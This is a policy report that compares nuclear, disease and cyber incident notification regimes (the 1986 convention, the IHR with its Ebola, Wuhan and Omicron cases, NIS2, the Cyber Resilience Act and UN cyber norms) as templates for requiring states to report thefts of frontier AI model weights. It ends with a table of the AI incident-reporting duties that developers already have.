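| Invented breach | Does the file cross a border? | Is the taker abroad? | Could harmful use occur abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a frontier model through rented servers in three countries | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
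| Someone posts a frontier model on a file-sharing network | Yes, within minutes | Unknown, and soon irrelevant | Yes |
| A foreign agent working at the developer carries out a drive | Probably | Not at first | Yes |
| An employee takes a copy home and keeps it there | Not yet | No | Yes |
| A hacker steals a small, outdated model | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but probably little |

Almost every breach would meet a test of whether the file crosses a border, because internet traffic takes whatever route is available and thieves use foreign servers to hide. Even the copy in the employee's home would count under a rule that included possible crossings, as the convention does, because it could be on another continent by the evening. The test would also be a poor guide to where harm occurs, since a stolen file can pass through a server in Brazil without affecting anyone there, whereas radioactive material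 does its damage where it lands.

A test based on the thief's location looks more useful, since governments worry most about theft by a foreign intelligence service. But investigators often do not know where an intruder is and may need months to find out. Until then, a government could withhold notice and truthfully say that the condition had not yet been met. It might also hesitate because a notice would imply that it blamed someone abroad. The rule would also exclude theft by a domestic criminal, who could sell the model to anyone.

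The remaining reading, that harmful use could occur abroad, comes closest to what receiving states care about. Almost every breach of a capable model meets this test, because a thief can choose targets anywhere. The outdated model also meets it, at least formally. To separate the cases, a government would have to ask how much harm the model could do, so the whole decision would depend on "significance", which the 1986 convention leaves undefined.

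Radiation specialists can manage without a treaty definition because they have measurements. In 1986 the Swedish radiation institute decided that a one-year-old should not receive more than 5 millisieverts of radiation a year from food. It calculated that this corresponded to 137 becquerels of caesium a day, assumed that the child ate about 0.3 kilograms of food, and rounded the result to a limit of 300 becquerels per kilogram. The institute worked in a hurry, using what it called common sense and rules of thumb, yet it found that other countries had set reasonably similar limits. Experts can test how well a model finds software flaws, but they cannot convert the score into a limit like this one, so two honest governments could disagree completely about the significance of the same breach.

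One argument for keeping a cross-border test is that states might accept the duty more readily if they only had to report events that affect others. The test might also spare a government from reporting a stolen copy that police recovered before it spread. That exception would be risky, because seizing a drive does not prove that nobody made a second copy. A rule for weights could instead presume that any breach of a covered model concerns other states, and its drafters could concentrate on deciding which models to cover.

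### No cloud to measure

Other states can check on a nuclear accident for themselves. In 1986 a filter in Stockholm revealed a reactor accident while Soviet officials were still denying it, and they announced it that same evening. After Fukushima, 37 states sent the IAEA monitoring data. A government that hides a large release must expect its neighbours to find out, probably within days, which gives it a reason to report even when the law is vague.

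Measurement has limits. In the ruthenium case, laboratories could trace the cloud to a region but could not make anyone admit to releasing it. States can also interfere with the instruments. After the Nyonoksa explosion, five of the seven Russian stations in the global network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data. Russia blamed technical problems, and a deputy foreign minister said sharing the data was voluntary. Still, in each case people outside the country knew something had happened and could start asking questions.

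Other states have nothing comparable to measure when weights are stolen covertly. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, which other governments cannot see. An intelligence service might learn of the theft from a source, or a victim might notice that an attacker is using an unusually capable model, but neither is as dependable as an air filter that technicians change three times a week. If the notifying state says nothing, other states may never know to ask. Copying the 1986 convention would therefore reproduce its vague threshold without the independent monitoring that makes it risky for a state to stay silent.

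## Disease outbreaks: how the International Health Regulations decide what is reported

The Early Notification Convention does not define "significance", so the state where an accident happens decides whether to warn others. The International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules for reporting serious disease events to the World Health Organization (WHO), leave states less discretion. They contain a short list of diseases that states must always report, and four questions for deciding whether to report any other event. The IHR also let WHO follow up news stories and rumours when a government has reported nothing.

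The present regulations date from 2005 and took effect in 2007. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a 2006 explanation of the reform, notes that the previous version covered only three diseases. SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, was new and therefore not on any list. The revised regulations define disease by its harm to people, whatever its source, so they also cover a chemical leak or a deliberate attack. By the end of 2011, WHO had used a secure website for governments to post 24 events reported by the United States. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, half of them concerned influenza, and the rest included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill.

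### From a local clinic to WHO

Reporting starts with local health workers, who must immediately tell the next level of the health system when they see more illness or death than expected. Regional officials, where a country has them, confirm the report and pass urgent cases to the national government, which must be able to assess them within 48 hours. If the event is notifiable, the government has 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO through its national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The government must then keep sending WHO what it learns, such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the control measures it has taken.

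The Regulations are looser than the limit of 72 hours from detection described in the account of American reporting, which adds the two periods together. The 48 hours appear in Annex 1 among the capacities that every state must build, not as a deadline for a particular event. The 24 hours begin only when the government has finished its assessment, so a government can put off the deadline by continuing to assess. Neither period includes the time before a clinic realises that something is wrong. Even so, 24 hours from a recorded decision is easier to check than the nuclear treaties' "as soon as possible" or "forthwith".

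### The always-notify list and the four questions

Annex 2 of the regulations contains the decision instrument, a fixed set of questions that officials use to assess an event. Under the text that WHO's member states adopted in 2024, a government must report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

Officials must apply the four questions to any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause. They must always do so for diseases on a separate list, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. Each question has sub-questions, and a yes to any of them counts as a yes to the main question. The state must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes.

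Requiring two yes answers excludes many events, such as an ordinary winter flu season, which may be serious but is expected, or a harmless rash with strange symptoms, which may be unusual but is not serious. A state must report an event that is both serious and unusual, even if officials see no particular risk that it will spread abroad. The 1986 nuclear convention requires notification only if an accident could have effects across a border. In Annex 2, the risk of spread abroad is one of four considerations, so a state cannot avoid reporting merely by answering no to it.

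Unlike the others, the question about travel and trade restrictions concerns how other countries may react rather than how dangerous the disease is. One of its sub-questions is whether foreign officials or the international media have asked for more information. A rumour in the foreign press can therefore produce one of the two yes answers needed for notification, which makes an event harder to keep quiet once people abroad have heard of it.

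### An Ebola outbreak as a worked example

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO (2026) gives enough detail to apply the four questions to what people knew that day. The answers below are illustrative, not an official assessment.

| Question | Some of the examples in Annex 2 | Ituri on 5 May 2026 |
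|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | High death rate, cases among health workers, need for outside help | Yes: four health workers had died within four days |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Unknown cause, symptoms worse than expected | Yes: nobody had identified the illness |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to cases abroad, recent travel, heavy international traffic | Probably: the area is busy, and the province borders Uganda and South Sudan |
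| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events, questions from abroad | Unclear until someone knew the cause |

Two answers were already yes, so on this reading the event was notifiable ten days before a laboratory identified the disease. The first 20 samples tested negative on a standard Ebola test. On 15 May the national laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus, a less common cause of Ebola disease that has no licensed vaccine. The government declared an outbreak that day, and Uganda confirmed that a man who had come from Congo had died of the disease.

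WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern, then the second-highest alert, on 16 May. WHO reported at the time that it was still "following up" with the two countries' focal points on the official notification. The formal notice apparently came later than the exchange of information, but the delay did little harm because WHO was already acting.

The more harmful delay came before the laboratory result. The first known patient had fallen ill three weeks earlier, on 24 April, in a region where fighting hindered investigators and other fevers are common. No reporting deadline would have shortened that period. By 23 November Congo had recorded 11,762 confirmed cases and 5,775 deaths, according to TASS's *Number of Ebola cases in DR Congo exceeds 11,700* (2026), and Kenya and Nigeria had each confirmed a first case in October.

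### When a government is unsure, or silent

Under Article 8, a government that has too little information to answer the four questions should still keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. It may also ask WHO for help in assessing the evidence. This gives a cautious official an option between filing a formal notice and saying nothing.

Article 9 helps WHO learn of outbreaks that governments have not reported. WHO may use reports from other sources, including journalists, doctors and online alert services, but before acting on them it must consult the government concerned and try to verify them. Other governments must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a risk outside their own territory, for example in an infected traveller. An airport clinic can thus reveal an unreported outbreak in another country, much as the Swedish air filters revealed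 the Chernobyl accident.

When WHO asks a government to verify a report, Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, on site if necessary. If the government refuses this offer and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account. WHO has no right to enter the country without permission.

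Nuclear treaties have no close equivalent to this procedure. The IAEA asked European states about the radioactivity that a Swedish station detected in 2020, but the 1986 convention did not require them to answer within 24 hours. A government that ignores a request under the IHR breaks a specific rule, although the regulations set no penalty.

### How well officials apply the questions

Haustein and colleagues tested the decision instrument in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, published in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in 2011. In 2009 they invited the focal points of 193 countries to assess ten fictitious events, and 74% responded. An expert panel independently assessed the same events and judged five notifiable.

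For those five, the share of focal points that agreed with the panel ranged from 76% to 91%, with a median of 82%. For the other five, which the panel considered not notifiable, it ranged from 42% to 60%, with a median of 51%. The focal points therefore had good sensitivity (they usually caught the events they should have reported) but poor specificity (they often reported events they didn't need to).

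A year later, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) examined the instrument itself in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* and found the same imbalance, but greater, with a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 38%. Only 35.5% of the events it marked for notification were of real international concern. They considered this many false alarms acceptable as long as WHO received few notices, and recommended more prescriptive criteria and better training for the officials who report.

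Tolerating unnecessary notices makes sense for disease, because WHO has staff who can read and file them, whereas a missed outbreak may kill thousands of people. It would make less sense if every notice went straight to nearly two hundred governments, each of which had to decide whether to act.

Both studies measure officials' judgement of what is notifiable, but not their willingness to report it. An official who marks a fictitious outbreak as notifiable does not have to explain the decision to a trade minister. The quarter of focal points that did not respond to Haustein and colleagues may also have been less familiar with the rules than those that did.

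*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, published in 2021, gives slightly more direct evidence of real decisions. 76% of respondents said they based their decisions to notify mostly or completely on Annex 2, while 13% had never notified WHO of a potential emergency. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify one. Their reasons included that the outbreak was local and that they had applied Annex 2 late, and one answered "maybe fear of its impact". The true share is probably higher than 5%, because officials had to admit to a possible breach of the rules, and because a focal point may never hear of an event that a minister has decided to keep quiet.

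### Wuhan, December 2019

The first weeks of COVID-19 are the best-known test of these rules. WHO's member states asked for a review in 2020. The resulting Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, reconstructed the events in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021).

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent urgent notices to local hospitals about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices soon appeared online, and ProMED, an internet service that circulates disease alerts, reported the news. The next day the commission published a statement about 27 cases. WHO learned of the outbreak from that statement and from ProMED, not from a notification by the Chinese government. On 1 January it asked China to verify the reports. China sent details of 44 cases on 3 January, about two days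 later, although Article 10 allows 24 hours.

Annex 2 probably required a notice by 31 December at the latest. The cause was unknown, which is the annex's first example of an unusual event, and several patients were severely ill. An official who wanted to wait could have argued that 27 cases was a small number in a city of eleven million, and that nobody had shown clear evidence of spread between people. Whether the event was serious would then have depended on whether it had "the potential" for a high impact, and officials can disagree about that, in good faith or not.

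People in Wuhan also had reasons to keep quiet. In early January the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat about an illness resembling SARS. A national duty to notify depends on local people reporting bad news, which they are unlikely to do if they expect to be punished for it.

The Panel blamed others besides China. WHO informed other governments on 5 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, which the Panel thought he could have done a week earlier. Many governments then waited through February to see what would happen, despite the warning, so earlier notice might have helped less than the dates suggest.

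The Panel recommended giving WHO the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice, but member states have granted neither power.

### What happened to South Africa

South Africa did roughly what the regulations are meant to encourage when its laboratories found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021. South African scientists announced the variant publicly the next day, and within hours the United Kingdom said it would stop flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. By 29 November the United States had barred most travellers from eight countries in the region, although WHO was advising against such bans.

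South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants. The bans also threatened the work that had produced the warning. Tulio de Oliveira, one of the scientists who announced the variant, told Nature that his team might run out of sequencing chemicals because so few flights were arriving. Dutch laboratories found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had told WHO, so the bans could delay the variant's spread but could not keep it out of Europe. The United Kingdom lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

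The governments that closed their borders had some justification, because they knew almost nothing about the variant and even a week's delay might have let hospitals prepare and more people get vaccinated. Article 43 of the regulations allows a state to go beyond WHO's advice if it has scientific grounds. A state whose measures significantly disrupt travel must explain them to WHO, which may ask it to reconsider but cannot make it stop. South African hotel owners would still have lost business, and the next health minister with an outbreak to report would have little encouragement to do so quickly.

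In its advice on the 2026 Ebola outbreak, WHO told all countries not to close their borders or restrict trade, arguing that such measures come from fear and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. Other countries had not shown South Africa that restraint, and WHO still had no means of enforcing it.

### Did early reporting help anyone?

Reporting helped other countries prepare, even when it went badly for the country that reported. Laboratories abroad could search for Omicron almost at once, because a common COVID-19 test gave a distinctive partial result for it. Five days after Omicron was reported to WHO, British advisers extended booster vaccinations to all adults. In January 2020, when a Chinese team published the genetic sequence of the original virus, laboratories elsewhere began designing tests and vaccines within days. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease Caused By Bundibugyo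 Virus* (2026), the Director-General thanked Congo and Uganda for their frankness about the danger to others and said it had allowed other countries to prepare.

As with a warning about stolen weights, though, most of the benefit went to other countries. A government that reports can still get help. WHO sent experts, protective equipment and sampling kits to Ituri, and a country that needs such help has good reason to ask early. South Africa needed much less help, so it had less to gain. Governments also have an incentive to report because patients travel and foreign laboratories will eventually identify the disease. A government that expects this may prefer to announce the outbreak itself.

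Both incentives would be weaker for a weight breach. A country with advanced AI companies may want little technical help from others, and a covert theft may never come to light. But the penalty for reporting would be easy to impose, because foreign customers could cancel contracts with the developer or allies could stop sharing sensitive information with its government. As with Omicron, the countries with the best detection would report the most breaches and could look the least secure.

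### The 2024 amendments and the states outside them

WHO's members agreed on amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments did not change the 24-hour rule, the four questions or the threshold of two yes answers. The clearest change to Annex 2 is that it now specifically lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that states must assess using the four questions. The Wuhan outbreak in December 2019 fits that description almost exactly, although the old text already covered events of unknown cause.

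Other amendments strengthen the wording of existing provisions. A state that lacks enough information to complete the decision instrument "should" now consult WHO, where the earlier text said "may". The same change applies to WHO sharing information about a state that has refused its help. The amendments also created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and a committee of all the parties to support implementation. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, reported that the committee's first meeting would run from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The article that establishes the committee describes it as "non-punitive", so it is unlikely to penalise a state that reports late.

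Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not reject them in time. Eleven states rejected this set by the end of 2025: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they expect to withdraw their rejections afterwards. New Zealand became the twelfth in March 2026. Its foreign minister said that decisions about New Zealanders' health belong in Wellington, not Geneva, as quoted in Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the decision. The earlier text, including its reporting duties, still binds states that reject the amendments but remain parties.

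The United States formally rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, objected that the amendments could interfere with the country's right to set its own health policy. Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports that they also complained that the changes did not protect WHO from political influence and censorship, particularly by China, during epidemics. WHO's Director-General replied that the amendments respect sovereignty and that WHO cannot order lockdowns. The reply is correct about lockdowns but does not answer the complaint about China, which concerns whether WHO can get honest information from a powerful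 member.

The United States then left WHO in January 2026, and Argentina followed in March. It is less clear whether the older reporting duties still bind them. Barnett writes that the duties do not. Yet in 2025 the State Department thought the amendments would bind the United States despite its planned withdrawal, so it rejected them. The regulations let a non-member join by notifying its acceptance, but they do not clearly settle what happens to a party that leaves WHO.

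Relations have not improved since. World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), a strongly partisan account, reports that the head of the US disease-control agency cited "divisive ideologies" and an unresolved dispute over sharing pathogens and drug patents. If a rule on weight breaches relied on a similar international body, the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, could raise the same objections about sovereignty.

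## Cyber incidents: European reporting rules and United Nations contact points

Under the IHR, a government can delay a notice by taking longer to assess the event. European cyber law instead requires a short warning within a day, even if the facts are uncertain, and fuller reports later. It also deals with digital harm, which makes it an obvious template for a rule on stolen weights. Outside the European Union (EU), states have made only voluntary commitments to warn each other of cyber incidents.

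The main European law is the NIS2 Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022). It applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024.

### Three reports under Article 23

NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Organisations must report only significant incidents. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's operations or financial loss to it, or considerable material or non-material damage to other people or companies.

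The organisation reports to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), an office that helps victims deal with attacks, or to another authority chosen by the state. It reports in three stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning. This indicates, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
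2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notice with a first assessment of the severity and impact. It adds any available indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that help others recognise the same intruder.
3. Within a month of the second report, it sends a final report on the likely cause, the countermeasures and any impact across borders. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

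If a company becomes aware of an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it sends the fuller notice on Thursday, its final report is due by 4 April. The CSIRT should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company wants it, advice on limiting the damage.

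These deadlines depend on what "aware" means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets detailed rules for cloud companies, data centres and some other digital businesses, says a company is aware once an initial assessment has given it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. It must make that assessment promptly after noticing something suspicious or receiving a tip from a customer, an authority or the press. A company can still delay the deadline by investigating slowly, but the deadline starts to run once the company is reasonably certain, even if its investigation is unfinished.

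Staged reporting, like the two-step notices of the 1986 nuclear convention, suits weight breaches because early findings can change, as Fireworks AI's did. A rule requiring one complete report would force a company either to wait or to send something it might later have to retract. With staged reports, everyone expects corrections. NIS2 also provides that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason for its lawyers to advise waiting.

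This approach has drawbacks: a company must write its first report when its security staff are busiest, and some early warnings will prove unfounded. A false alarm does little harm when one company contacts one national office, but more when one government alerts another. Governments would therefore need to state clearly in their first notices which facts were confirmed.

### From one member state to the others

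Article 23(6) requires national authorities to inform other affected member states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "where appropriate", and in particular when an incident concerns two or more member states. They pass on the type of information the company reported while protecting the company's confidentiality and commercial interests. Each country also has a single point of contact, which forwards the company's notification to its counterparts in affected states if the CSIRT or competent authority asks.

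For example, an attack on a hosting company in the Netherlands might disable booking systems in Belgian hospitals. In its early warning, the company would tell the Dutch authorities that it suspected an attack and that the effects could cross the border. The authorities would then have to inform Belgium and ENISA.

The fixed deadlines apply only to the company. The Dutch government must act "without undue delay" and decides for itself which states are affected, which is hardly stricter than Article 5 of the CPPNM. NIS2 also lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential interests in national security, public security or defence. The main improvement is the company's dated report, which makes it harder for the government to claim later that it did not know.

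There is no known public figure for how often member states warn each other about incidents. Their contact points send ENISA summaries every three months, with anonymised totals of the incidents, threats and near misses reported to them, but Article 23 does not require them to count the warnings they pass to other governments.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its shared platform

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act leaves less to national discretion. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under Article 14, manufacturers must report severe incidents affecting a product's security and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) gives 11 September 2026 as the start date. The duty applies to manufacturers wherever they are based and to products already on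 sale, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Most of the act's other requirements will apply from December 2027.

The first two deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the second report, while the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available. Manufacturers submit every report through a single online platform run by ENISA. Each report goes to both ENISA and the responsible national CSIRT.

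In the early warning, the manufacturer must list the member states where the product is available. According to the European Commission, the first CSIRT then shares the notification without delay with the CSIRTs of all those states, although it may hold back in exceptional cases on cybersecurity grounds. The recipients therefore depend on where the product is sold, which is a matter of record, so no official has to judge which countries are "affected". This is the part of the European system most worth copying for weight breaches, because nobody can predict which countries a breach will harm. A rule for weights could be equally mechanical, for example by sending every notice to all participating states.

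The act would probably not cover most weight breaches. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) explains that software that runs remotely and that users only access is not necessarily a covered product. Many people use frontier models this way. Even if a model is part of a covered product, such as an app that depends on it, stealing a copy of the weights does not by itself make the app less secure for its users.

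### Early experience and the digital omnibus

The platform went live on schedule, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), but some features were missing. ENISA published the platform's address only the day before the launch, according to the *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* on the unofficial site cyberresilienceact.eu. The platform accepted only mandatory reports, and ENISA had postponed voluntary ones without giving a date. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's cybersecurity authority, NCSC Ireland, gives an emergency email address that companies may use only when ENISA has declared the platform offline. A system for reporting stolen weights would need a similar backup, since an attacker might disable the main channel. No public count of the reports filed in the first months is known,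 so it is too early to judge whether the platform speeds up warnings.

Evidence on older European reporting rules is mixed. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026), which describes how a large manufacturer prepared for NIS2, cites earlier research by Busetti and Scanni. They found that incident reporting helps prompt a rapid response and may improve policy, but that limited capacity and reluctance to report can make it harder to learn from incidents.

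The EU is also reconsidering where companies send their reports. In 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the digital omnibus, under which companies would report through one EU portal. ENISA would operate the portal and forward each report to the right national authority. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, explains that NIS2's rules on what triggers a report, what it must contain and when it is due would stay the same.

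Member states' governments preferred to receive the reports themselves. In October 2026 they agreed a position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that would replace the EU portal with a national entry point in each country. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that there would be an EU information point and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the omnibus has not yet changed Article 23.

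Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the governments also want to extend the separate deadline for reporting personal data breaches to 96 hours, and to require reports only when the risk to people is high. If governments that share a parliament and a court prefer national entry points, rival powers are unlikely to let companies report stolen weights directly to an international body.

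### A silent theft under NIS2

In a hypothetical case, an intruder spends 18 days copying the weights of a frontier model from a company in the EU. No service fails, customers notice nothing, and the developer still has its copy. The theft is an incident under NIS2 because it compromises the confidentiality of stored data, but whether anyone must report it depends on who held the weights.

| Who held the stolen weights? | Must they report the theft? |
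|---|---|
| A developer that fits none of the types of organisation listed in NIS2 | No, though it may report voluntarily |
| A developer that counts as a research organisation | Unclear: the general test of disruption, loss or damage applies |
| A developer that counts as a cloud company | Yes: it has lost its own trade secrets |
| A cloud or data-centre company storing the model for a developer | Probably: someone has maliciously breached the confidentiality of its data |

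The directive does not list AI developers as a type of organisation, so the first row may describe many of them. Some might count as research organisations, and those that sell access to their models over the internet might count as cloud companies. But the definition of cloud computing refers to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and lawyers could disagree about whether access to a single model qualifies.

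The general test works poorly when a thief copies model weights and keeps the copy secret. The theft does not disrupt the company's operations, and the company may lose no customers for years. The best argument for reporting is that the theft could cause considerable damage to others, for instance if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital. A reluctant company could reply that this damage would come from the thief's later decision, not from the incident, and that Article 23 concerns incidents with a significant impact on the services a company provides. Both readings are defensible, and the company is the first to decide whether it must report.

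The European Commission's detailed rules largely solve this problem for cloud and data-centre companies, because two of their provisions apply even without any disruption. The first makes an incident significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration (unauthorised copying out) of the company's own trade secrets. Unpublished weights should qualify, since they are valuable partly because the developer keeps them secret. A host that stores another company's model would not lose its own secret if the weights were stolen, but the second provision covers suspected malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of data related to its service.

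An incident is also significant for these companies if it causes a direct loss of more than €500,000, or 5% of annual turnover if that is lower. The calculation includes lost revenue, legal fees and forensic work, so the cost of investigating a serious theft could exceed the limit by itself.

The words "could cause" also mean that a cloud company cannot wait for proof that the weights were taken before reporting. If an intruder has reached the weights and the logs are missing, the intrusion could have led to the loss of a trade secret. The phrase "credible threat" in the CPPNM works in much the same way.

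Even if the company reports the theft, its government may not pass the warning on. The government must inform affected member states, but on the day of discovery it could say that none has been affected. NIS2 thus has the same weakness as the nuclear treaties when no one yet knows who will be harmed.

### The voluntary global layer

No global treaty requires states to report cyber incidents to each other. The closest substitute is a set of eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour, which a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed in 2015. Under these norms, states should cooperate in exchanging information and respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack. They should also not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, which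 resembles the principle in the Corfu Channel case.

In 2021 a UN working group open to all members reaffirmed the norms, and another expert group explained how to apply them. The expert group advised that a state affected by harmful cyber activity should notify the state from which the activity appears to come. The notified state should acknowledge the message, but doing so does not mean that it accepts the claim.

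This could help after a theft of weights. If the stolen files passed through a server in Brazil, the notifying state could ask the Brazilian authorities to preserve the server's records. But the guidance is about a victim notifying the apparent source of an attack. No norm specifically recommends that a government warn third countries when someone steals a dangerous file from one of its companies.

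The UN's global directory of contact points, launched in May 2024, makes such messages easier to send. States can name a diplomatic and a technical contact, and about half of the UN's members had done so by the launch. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs maintains the list and sends test messages to check that the contacts respond. Joining is voluntary and does not commit a state to report anything. There appears to be no public record of how many real incidents states have raised through the directory. A low number would be hard to interpret, because close allies have other channels.

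The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has a similar regional system. Its 57 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, but not China. They agreed on eleven cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and added five in 2016. Members undertake to name a contact point, update its details every year and tell the others of any change within 30 days. They may also consult one another to prevent a cyber incident from causing political or military tension. The measures are voluntary and do not require members to report any particular incident. There is no known public count of how often members have used the contacts in a real incident.

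These arrangements are still useful. An official with a tested telephone number can save hours in an emergency, and rival states have accepted the lists because joining commits them to so little. A rule for weight breaches could use the same contacts if those officials know whom to call about an AI model. Most are probably more used to dealing with viruses and network attacks.

### Why the European approach is hard to copy

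EU members work from the same definitions, so a warning from one means roughly the same thing to another. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice if it fails to put the NIS2 directive into national law or ignores its duties. In November 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states that had not fully transposed the directive. ENISA provides technical support, and national response teams work together regularly, which makes it easier for officials to trust an incomplete warning from abroad.

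Rival states have no common court that could enforce a duty to warn, and no agency they all trust with details of a breach. They may not agree on what counts as an incident. The state receiving the warning might be the thief, and the warning would then reveal that investigators had found the intrusion. EU governments spy on each other too, but they have stronger reasons to protect a system that their own banks and power companies depend on.

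The EU can require some foreign companies to report incidents directly, so this part of its approach does not depend on trust between governments. Under NIS2, a cloud company that offers services in the EU but has no establishment there must appoint a representative in a member state, which then has jurisdiction over the company. An American cloud company could have to report an incident to a European authority within 24 hours, even if the US government wanted to keep it quiet. Other countries with large markets could impose similar duties on foreign AI companies, but a company would face conflicting demands if its own government ordered it to stay silent.

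A government also needs to learn of a breach before it can warn anyone, and many countries lack reliable arrangements for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and British leaders, assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in sharing information about AI risks across borders. The assessment covers AI incidents in general, and countries might keep some arrangements secret, but the findings suggest that many governments would depend on a developer choosing to tell them about a theft.

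## What AI developers must already report to governments

A government that wants to warn others about a weight breach usually depends on the developer to report it first. If domestic law lets the developer stay silent, even a strict duty to notify other states will produce few warnings.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, gives the usual argument for making developers report, which is that companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks and may be reluctant to disclose bad news. Several governments now require reports of some kind, but their rules cover different events.

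### Six sets of rules

By December 2026, four of the rules in this table were in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Event covered | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient | Power to share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | Yes under the Act's definition; less clear under the Code | "Without undue delay" in the Act; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach in the Code | The EU's AI Office | Yes, with countries that have a confidentiality agreement |
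| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including theft of weights | Yes: death or bodily injury, in the case of weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | None stated, but the state may tell the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | May tell "other governmental entities" |
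| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency agency and Attorney General | None stated, but the state may tell the federal government |
| India, cyber incident directions of 2022 | Listed cyber incidents, including unauthorised access and data leaks | No | Six hours | CERT-In, the national cyber response team | Not addressed |
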